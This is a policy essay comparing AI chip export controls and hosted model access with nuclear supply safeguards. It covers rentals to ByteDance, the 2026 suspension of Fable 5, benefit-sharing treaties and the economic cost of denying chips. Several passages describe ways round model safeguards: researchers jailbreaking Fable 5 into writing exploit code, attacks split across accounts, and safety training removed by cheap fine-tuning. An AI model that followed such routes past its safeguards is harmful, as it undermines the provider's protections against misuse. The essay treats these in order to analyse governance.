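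A company's headquarters are often on public record, but its ownership may run through several countries. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used a data centre in Norway. Nscale, the British company that rented out the chips, had a contract with Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. At 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 B200s come to 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold.

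The deal predated the November rule, and Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims in that rule about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable. The deal still shows what operators now have to find out, and why they might be reluctant to look. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so Nscale could have lost most of its income by reporting Spring. IAEA inspectors don't put most of their agency's income at risk when they report a problem.

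American law tries to deal with companies' reluctance to find out by defining "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also publishes warning signs for exporters. One is a buyer whose address is close to that of a blacklisted company. Another is a large order of AI chips from a business that would not normally need them, such as a freight forwarder. These signs can justify more questions, but a competent front company will avoid the first one by renting an office at a plausible address.

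Technology can help verify the chip's location. Nvidia has a tracking tool that covers 100,000 GPUs and plans to require location checks from companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date. The article also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

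That is enough to tell Norway from China, but not always Singapore from the part of Malaysia across the strait. It would help officials catch smugglers. In the ByteDance case, though, the chips were where they were supposed to be, and their location did not show who was using them.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The November rule makes one direct attempt to identify a civilian use. Its licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which BIS illustrates with "those used by online retailers or social media companies". BIS's stated reason is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

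A recommender system uses records of past behaviour to predict what a person is likely to watch, read or buy. It scores thousands of videos or products and shows the person the highest-scoring ones. Large platforms do this billions of times a day and need many AI chips for it. The exemption could therefore spare much ordinary business, including much of ByteDance's.

A model that ranks videos is of little use for designing a weapon, so the exemption is reasonable given most of BIS's concerns. It fits less well with BIS's concern about "weaponized disinformation", which the agency lists among the dangers of advanced AI, because a recommender determines which posts millions of people see. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because lawmakers feared that China could manipulate the app's recommendations.

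The larger difficulty is that ByteDance also develops language models. If it rents 2,000 chips and says they will rank videos, the operator can confirm that ByteDance has videos to rank but cannot tell from the chips' TPP or location whether they are being used for that. The same chips could switch to training a language model overnight.

Operators could start with the records they already keep, including the number of chips in each job, their power use and the traffic between them. Training a large language model keeps many chips busy together for weeks. Serving recommendations produces a stream of short requests that rises by day and falls at night, but a chatbot's traffic follows much the same pattern. Platforms also have to train their recommenders, and many newer recommenders use the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Operators could probably use these records to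 catch a customer that didn't try to hide its activity, but a careful customer could make a forbidden job look like a permitted one.

Checking the software would give firmer evidence. An operator could set the hardware to run only programs that an independent auditor had examined. The auditor would also need to see the training data, since nearly the same program can be trained on shopping records or intelligence reports. ByteDance would then have to show outsiders one of its most valuable secrets and wait for approval whenever it changed the code. It might also need permission from Beijing, because China has restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020.

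A nuclear inspector can do without most of this, because uranium retains evidence of how it was processed. Inspectors wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant with cotton cloths, and a laboratory measures the particles they pick up, which can reveal enrichment that took place years earlier. The evidence still needs interpretation. When the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on imported equipment, and the agency had to investigate where the equipment came from. By contrast, a chip's memory is overwritten by the next job. An inspector who reached the Norwegian data centre a week late could count the B200s and test their speed, but would need the operator's logs to find out what they had been computing.

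## Supplying AI's benefits without handing over the chips

A company that rents out chips may not know what its customers compute with them, but one that sells answers from its own model has a much better idea, because every question and answer passes through its servers. The best reply to the claim that nobody can supply AI's benefits without its military capability rests on this difference. A doctor who asks a model to check a diagnosis needs the answer, not the chips that produced it. If that holds for most of what a country wants from AI, a supplier can keep the hardware and deliver the benefit over a network, much as a nuclear supplier can sell reactor fuel and keep the enrichment plant.

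Using a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one of today's strongest models at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word. At that price, a million questions of 2,000 tokens each, with answers of 500 tokens, cost $36,000. A single AI agent working for hours on a piece of software can use millions of tokens, so heavy users pay much more, but they still don't have to build a data centre.

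### How hosted access works

The developer loads the model's weights onto chips in its own data centre or one it rents from a cloud company such as Amazon. A customer opens an account and sends a request, either by typing into an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests automatically. The chips run the model and the customer receives the result, while the weights stay in the data centre.

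The provider can act against misuse at several points. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's use of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the company tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model. It also reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse that a check on a single request would miss. A provider can also suspend an account or stop serving a whole country.

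The provider sees the prompts, the answers, the amount of use and roughly where the connection comes from. It doesn't see what the customer is trying to achieve, and it may know little about who is behind the account. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may own the program or be planning to break into it.

Customers can build products on a hosted model, but they can't inspect its weights, run it offline or keep using it after the provider retires it. They can still obtain some of its capability by training a smaller model on its answers, as the Chinese military unit did with GPT-3.5.

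Renting chips over a network, which the American remote-access rule restricts, gives the provider much less control because customers bring their own models. Dennis and colleagues point out that a cloud company can still adjust or withdraw this access, which it can't do with chips it has shipped.

### One model for two groups of users

Hosting also lets a developer release a model in stages, starting with a few users it trusts. About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months,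 and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations it had chosen.

A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defending software. Nuclear suppliers separate fuel from weapon material by enrichment level, but these two products had the same weights, so the difference between them depended on Anthropic keeping control of the servers.

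The safeguards seem to hinder most civilian work only slightly. In Anthropic's results for the current versions, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards hinder security work more. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for fuller access through verification programmes.

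### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export control order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone but left its older models running.

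The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every one it tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government's letter gave no details to weigh against it. If the tests were sound, the order took a model away from its users for doing something that other models would also do.

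Allies fared no better than anyone else. The Next Web (2026) reports that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". It also says that European governments, companies and research institutions lost access without notice, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's inclusion may be wrong, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June only that Anthropic was about to give the agency access. Some organisations apparently kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

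On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*). The organisations Anthropic readmitted at that point were American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so the government's concern went beyond one company.

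Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes the order as Washington's first effective use of a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) has the heading "Dependence Day?", and French leaders called for more support for Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The same events were reassuring for anyone worried about misuse, because Anthropic could withdraw its models from the whole world on a Friday evening. No government could have done that with exported chips or published weights.

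### The fuel for Tarapur

India had been through a slower version of this. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised 30 years of enriched fuel for India's first nuclear power station, two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India accepted safeguards on the station and agreed to run it on American fuel. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the United States demanded safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities under a new law. India refused, arguing that a later law couldn't change an existing contract.

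The dispute lasted four years. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved a shipment of 38 tons of fuel that the American nuclear regulator had opposed, and the Senate let it go ahead by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with safeguards still in place. France stopped in the 1990s, and China and then Russia took over. Tarapur sometimes ran below full power to save fuel, but the cut-off never forced it to close.

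A reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, and its operator can store fuel for the next one. Fable 5's customers could not store anything and had no warning. But most could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's within hours, while Tarapur needed a new supplier and a diplomatic agreement. An order covering every American model would have been far more serious, because the best remaining alternatives would have been Chinese.

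The reasons for the two cut-offs also differed. Washington held back India's fuel because of what India had done and refused to do, although India could reply that the plutonium in its device hadn't come from Tarapur. Fable 5's foreign users had done nothing to cause their cut-off, and the complaint concerned a flaw in the product. Dependence on American fuel helped restrain Taiwan because its officials knew which actions would end the supply. A customer that can lose access however well it behaves has no such incentive for restraint and has good reason to build its own system.

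### Trading access for restraint

A treaty could set the conditions customers must meet to keep their access. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states willing to follow its rules.

Members that profit most from AI would have to share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients would help write the terms and could choose among cheaper access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, training, and cash.

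In return, every member would regulate its most advanced AI to a common safety standard and help keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Experts from a central organisation would inspect or evaluate members, and members would review one another. The most influential states would also use their own intelligence services to spot violations. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

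O'Keefe worries that if sharing is generous, a state could collect chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Hosted access largely removes that danger, because a state that leaves keeps only the answers it has already received. But for the same reason, hosted access gives recipients less independence than any other form of sharing, and O'Keefe wants the arrangement to empower them.

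Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes supplying the chips themselves under a "Secure Chips Agreement". Participating countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the standards of a new International AI Agency. Those states would have to regulate the training of the largest models, for instance by requiring risk assessments and independent tests. Belfield bases the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear supplies conditional on safeguards.

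Verification would begin with a registry that recorded the owner of every advanced chip from factory to scrapyard. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start one. Auditors would then visit a random sample of suppliers and data centres to check that the chips were where the registry listed them. A state that broke the rules could keep its chips, but Belfield expects those chips to fall behind newer ones within a few years, so the threat of refusing new chips would matter.

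Future chips could have some rules built in. One option is to limit how fast a chip exchanges data with others, which would make it hard to join thousands together for training but would still let each run a finished model. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to low-enriched fuel, but it is a weaker barrier because an army could use the same chips to run thousands of separate copies of a model trained by someone else. Another option is a chip that slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate from abroad. Its owner would be as vulnerable to being cut off as any customer of Fable 5, despite having the hardware on site.

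Belfield accepts that critics could call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, and that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related plan by Trager and colleagues to certify whole countries. An international body would check whether each state met common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. States would then be under pressure to meet the standards because they could lose customers as well as suppliers.

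Other proposals start from the benefits. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems and the money those systems earn. Donors could tie any of these to safety rules, but some need much more checking than others. Somebody has to monitor shared chips, while a payment from AI profits gives the recipient no model to misuse. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects such as internet infrastructure and applications for health or farming. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also combines shared profits and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

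Suppliers have their own reasons to share. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly because this would "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Bush's offer of reactor fuel had a similar purpose, and recipients may be just as suspicious of an offer of AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use shared AI to force policies on a weaker one.

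An international provider would be harder for one government to switch off. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire advanced systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. It would resemble the IAEA's fuel bank, except that the bank's uranium is useful for as long as reactors need it, while a stored model would soon be out of date. The Collaborative would therefore need a steady supply of new models. If it got them from American companies, an American export order could still stop the supply.

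### Triggers agreed in advance

The bargain could also depend on what models can do. If-then commitments, which Hatz and a co-author prefer to limits on hardware, work this way. Governments would have to choose a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. They would also have to choose a test for it and the steps a developer must take if a model passed. A developer could restrict the model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the steps wouldn't have to include a ban.

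In June 2026 nobody had agreed on a trigger. The government saw a successful jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and treated it as grounds for withdrawal. Anthropic saw a minor one. It has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
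- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. But companies that lose money when a model goes offline shouldn't do the scoring alone. Anthropic has offered the government earlier access so that officials can run their own tests.

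In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues object that evaluations can't find dangers nobody has thought to test for. They prefer a limit on training compute, which applies before the model exists, and would use evaluations to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Belfield similarly argues that evaluations may come too late, because a thief could steal a model before anyone had finished testing it.

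These are strong objections to relying on tests alone before a developer trains a very powerful model or publishes its weights. They matter less for hosted access, because a provider that discovers a new danger after release can partly correct for what the tests missed by adding a classifier or withdrawing the model.

### What hosted customers give up

A provider can refuse requests because it sees each conversation, but this reduces the customer's privacy. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A foreign army probably wouldn't send its war plans to an American server under those terms, which helps separate civilian from military use. But a tax office or a hospital may also have good reasons to reject those terms. Anthropic plans to run the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would help with part of the problem.

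Hosted models also reflect the priorities of the companies that make them. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers. Local developers can build applications on top of a foreign model, but they depend on its owner to improve its performance in a language with few paying customers. The better jobs may stay abroad too. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

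Permitted users can also do harm. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A patient attacker can break a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. Vetting helps with 200 organisations, but it would have to become much quicker and cheaper to cover hundreds of thousands. At that scale, providers would face the same problem with front companies that export officials have.

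### Countries that use AI without hosting it

Many countries already depend on computing abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud regions, clusters of data centres that cloud companies open to customers, in 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs. China and the United States had 49 GPU regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. The count suggests that more than 160 of the 193 UN members have no public GPU cloud on their own soil, though it leaves out private and government clusters.

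Yet Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries. That measures supply rather than use, but there is some evidence of use too. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. By Lehdonvirta and colleagues' count, at least 26 of those countries had no public GPU cloud, so using AI at work doesn't require local chips.

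Export licences for chips would do little for the many people who lack internet access or can't afford a subscription. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is at least 21% of average income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income.

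### Open weights as a second route

A country that doesn't want to rely on a foreign provider can download an open-weight model. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open weights as one of the best routes to AI for countries that can't train their own. Smaller models run on ordinary servers, and local developers can adapt them to their own language and laws. Foreign companies don't see the data, and an export order can't disable a copy already on the server. Gomes also cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in under two years.

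The supplier gives up its control in the process, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Qi and colleagues also removed the safeguards from a hosted model, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But OpenAI could inspect the examples and close the account, and a supplier can't do either once the model is on a private server.

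Gomes argues that restricting open models would drive users to smugglers and unsupervised providers, and prefers to make open models safer through hardware. Special chips would record large training jobs or block unapproved ones. This might work in big data centres, but Gomes's case for open weights rests on small models running on the conventional servers that poorer countries already have. Those servers lack the special chips, and removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes too little computing to stand out.

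Open weights also leave a country dependent on whoever trains the next model. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and China's draft controls on frontier weights could stop those companies from publishing new ones. Countries that had downloaded the earlier models could keep using them indefinitely, but they might not get better ones.

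## What denial costs the excluded

A country that can rent a foreign model, or download one, loses less when it can't buy chips. How much less depends on three things, which a simple formula combines:

Cost of denial = V × L × S

V is the value at stake, measured as a share of the country's GDP. L is the share of that value users lose when they switch to the next-best substitute. S is the share of demand that the rule cuts off.

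If a technology were worth 2% of a hypothetical country's GDP, the best substitute provided three-quarters of the benefit, and an export rule blocked 40% of what buyers wanted, denial would cost the country 2% × 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.2% of GDP a year. With the other figures unchanged, the cost would rise to 0.6% if the technology were worth 6% of GDP, to 0.4% if the substitute provided only half the benefit, and to 0.5% if the rule blocked every purchase. With a perfect substitute, the cost would be zero however valuable the technology. Critics of chip controls therefore can't establish that denial costs more for AI than for nuclear power just by showing that AI is more useful.

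The formula is only an illustration. It treats every blocked purchase as equally valuable, although a country short of chips would presumably give up its least valuable uses first. It also leaves out companies that are never founded because chips are unavailable.

### Reactors and their substitutes

Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy. The world spends roughly 3% of its income on electricity, so a country that wanted a fifth of its supply from reactors would spend about 0.6% of GDP on that share. Without reactors, it could burn coal or gas, build dams, put up solar panels or import power. If those alternatives cost 20% more, denying it any reactors would cost it 0.12% of GDP a year. The figure would be higher for a country with no fuel of its own and little sun.

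Suppliers seldom refuse reactors, however. Their strictest controls apply to enrichment and reprocessing, and a country without an enrichment plant can buy enrichment abroad. A large reactor needs 120,000 separative work units a year, which cost $18 million at an assumed price of $150 each. Its electricity is worth about $640 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. Even if the country could enrich uranium at home for half the price, buying abroad would cost it only $9 million more a year, or 1.4% of the value of the electricity and 0.008% of GDP.

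The United Arab Emirates made this trade in a 2009 agreement with the United States, giving up enrichment and reprocessing. It bought four reactors from South Korea and now gets about a quarter of its electricity from them. The calculation leaves out the risk that a supplier will cut off fuel, as happened to India at Tarapur.

### Whether supplier controls held programmes back

Developing countries have complained for decades that export controls infringe their rights under Article IV. Goodman finds little empirical evidence for that claim. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI looked for data and found very little (*Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). The Nuclear Suppliers Group doesn't publish its members' licensing decisions, but in 2022 it said that suppliers had refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned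 states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

The European Union does publish some totals. In 2022 its members refused 813 licences for all types of dual-use goods, and the refused exports were worth 0.04% of all EU goods exports to the rest of the world. That percentage understates how much trade the controls prevent. Total exports include goods such as cars and cheese, which need no such licence, and the refusals exclude buyers who never applied because they expected to fail. The EU also doesn't report how many of the refusals were for nuclear goods.

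Better evidence comes from research on why countries succeed or fail in building nuclear power. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies, which mostly attribute the outcome to domestic politics and finances and to shocks such as reactor accidents, and seldom to export controls. They also cite trade data showing that countries that adopt export controls tend to trade more in high technology, but this may only be because countries with growing high-tech industries are more likely to adopt them.

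Export controls substantially reduced India's nuclear power output. In 2008 its power reactors ran at about half their capacity, largely because the country was short of uranium and most suppliers wouldn't sell it any. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual conditions that year, and by 2011 the reactors were running at nearly 80%. But not all of India's facilities were under safeguards, so its experience fits the suppliers' claim about whom they refuse.

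The complaints concern more than lost electricity. Egypt objects to suppliers demanding the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, because the NPT doesn't require it. Pakistan resents India's exemption, and some states call the Nuclear Suppliers Group a cartel. Cuba and Iran protest sanctions, and Goodman notes that such complaints are usually about damage to the wider economy rather than limits on nuclear cooperation.

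China has raised these grievances in three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. They passed with 78 votes in favour in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, and 53 states voted against each time. Supporters included members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group such as South Africa and Kazakhstan. According to Maletta and colleagues, several governments and commentators believe that China's real target is American controls on semiconductors. The votes are good evidence of resentment and of a growing link between complaints about nuclear technology and complaints about chips, but they don't show that any country went without a reactor.

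### What AI is worth

Estimates of AI's economic value differ far more than estimates for electricity. At the low end, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) calculates that AI would raise US productivity by 0.66% over ten years and, with some extra investment, GDP by about 1%. The productivity estimate is the product of three figures: AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, and doing so would cut the cost of each task by about 14%.

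*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, Goldman Sachs, 2023) predicted a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years. It also started from the share of tasks that AI could do, but assumed that businesses would automate many more of them and that most displaced workers would find other productive work. It predicted that US productivity would grow almost 1.5 percentage points faster each year once adoption was widespread.

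A much higher estimate assumes that AI could replace human workers in nearly every job. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) considered growth of around 30% a year, ten times the normal rate. They thought it plausible but didn't think anyone should be confident of it.

Productivity statistics don't yet show a gain on that scale. Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown about 2% a year since. Even if AI had caused all of that improvement, it would be a third of the Goldman Sachs figure, and the improvement began before most companies had used a chatbot. Acemoglu forecasts a gain of less than 0.1 points a year, which is too small to detect in such data. The statistics are therefore evidence against a large gain so far, but they can't show how large the gain will be once companies have reorganised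 around AI.

Studies find that AI helps individual workers, but that the gains shrink in the wider economy. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should help. Users saved about 3% of their time, and their pay and hours barely changed. Both studies concern models that are several generations old, and people who use the newest models use them much more heavily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has been doubling roughly every month. Heavier use doesn't necessarily mean more output, but it suggests that the Danish result will soon be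 out of date.

AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, according to *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper. Its model accounts for how much a country's industries could use AI, how well prepared the country is, and whether it has access to the technology and data. Better access narrowed the gap in the model but probably wouldn't close it.

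The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* comes closer to estimating the value of access. In its simulations, AI raises incomes in low-income countries by about 8% by 2040 if they stay as far behind technologically as they are now, and by about 15% if they halve the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely. The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an export rule. Infrastructure here includes broadband and electricity as well as computing, so a country could get every chip it asked for and still gain only 8%.

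### Whether 50,000 chips would have been enough

The American government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule's three-year quota of about 50,000 H100s per country is a good test of how much demand such a rule would cut off.

Chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs and production records that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18%, the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s, went to all remaining countries, including some that faced no quota, such as Japan and Germany.

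About 150 countries had quotas, which totaled 7.5 million H100s. That is twice what all countries outside the United States and China had acquired by the end of 2025. Many of the countries with quotas would have run out of money long before they reached the limit. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) puts the price of a full quota at roughly $1.25 billion, about 3% of annual GDP for an economy the size of Nepal's and 0.03% for India's.

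The quota looks tighter over its full three years, because the market is growing so fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, 60% of the 20 million, or 12 million, would have been sold in 2025 alone. Continuing the trend shows how quickly a fixed quota shrinks beside the market:

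| Year | World sales, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 H100s as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 million | 0.42% |
| 2026 | 30 million | 0.17% |
| 2027 | 75 million | 0.07% |
| 2028 | 188 million | 0.03% |

Growth may slow, and Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the quota would fall to 0.19% of sales by 2027.

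To estimate which countries would have reached the limit, suppose that the 150 countries took half of the 18% that goes to neither the United States nor China, and split it in proportion to their GDPs, which total about $28 trillion. In 2025 alone, only about five countries, including India, Brazil and Mexico, would have wanted more than 50,000 H100s. Over the three years to the end of 2027, roughly 40 countries would have, all with GDPs above about $130 billion. The rule would have blocked about 97% of India's demand and 70% of Vietnam's over that period, but none of the demand from Nepal and some 110 other countries.

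The quota therefore wouldn't have restricted the typical country, at least before 2028. It would have restricted larger economies, where most people under quotas live, and places that wanted to serve foreign customers. Harithas reports that Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a deal allowing the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times the three-year quota.

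The rule also had several ways round the national limit:

- A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances, as Perkins Coie explains.
- Less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20 didn't count, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).
- Nor did the imports of a local company that Washington had approved, such as the Emirati firm G42, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Harithas puts the ceiling for such a company at about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
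- An approved American cloud company could put up to 7% of its computing power in any one of these countries. A company with 2 million H100s could therefore have installed 140,000 in Vietnam, nearly three times the national quota.

Because of these routes, the rule limited who could own a large cluster in Vietnam more than it limited how much computing Vietnam could have. The percentages above are therefore upper limits on the demand it would have cut off. Smuggling also reduces the share of demand that other rules actually cut off. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

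### Losing the chips

The rule measured the quota in computing power, so it would allow fewer chips as chips became faster. Harithas argues that this is another way the quota would shrink, because 50,000 H100s equal only 21,987 of Nvidia's later B200s or 13,192 of its GB300s. But the fewer, newer chips would do the same amount of arithmetic. A hospital with enough computing to read its scans in 2025 would still have enough in 2027, and better algorithms would let it read more scans.

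A company trying to build a leading model would be much worse off, because it has to keep up with rivals. By Epoch AI's figures, the quota equalled half the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 and a sixth by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, so a country's quota went from being equivalent to 13% of OpenAI's computing power to 3%.

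Most users outside the large economies wouldn't notice a domestic chip shortage, because the AI they use already runs in data centres abroad. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports AI use in nearly 150 countries, although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. For these users, hosted access replaces local chips and preserves most of the benefit.

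China has lost more, because American chip controls on it have been strict since 2022 and leading American companies don't offer their models there. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there does about half as much as the average chip elsewhere. The article attributes this to export controls and reliance on weaker chips, though Beijing's own pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips must also play a part. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. Egan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

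Yet Chinese developers haven't fallen behind in proportion to their shortage of chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Zhipu had less computing power, but it could also learn from American models' answers. The shortage probably affects how good a country's models are less than how many copies it can run at once. The number of copies matters more as people give long jobs to AI agents.

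### Losing hosted access

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT was a small experiment in losing only the hosted model. OpenAI blocked Italian users at the end of March 2023, after the country's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data, and restored access four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many people were getting round the block, since use of tools that disguise a computer's location rose sharply.

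The drop shows how quickly people come to depend on a model, even one as limited as ChatGPT was then. People might not recover as easily from another ban, because a government determined to enforce it could require proof of identity, and customers who had handed whole projects to AI agents would find it harder to work without them.

The best substitute for hosted access is an open model, which is about half a year behind if cyber skills are a fair guide to other skills. The cost of that delay depends on how fast AI's benefits are growing. If they reach 7% of GDP after ten years in equal steps, a half-year delay lowers a country's GDP by 0.35% at any given time. Using Acemoglu's estimate of the benefits, the loss is 0.05%. If AI made economies grow by 30% a year, the same delay would leave the country about 12% poorer than one that was up to date.

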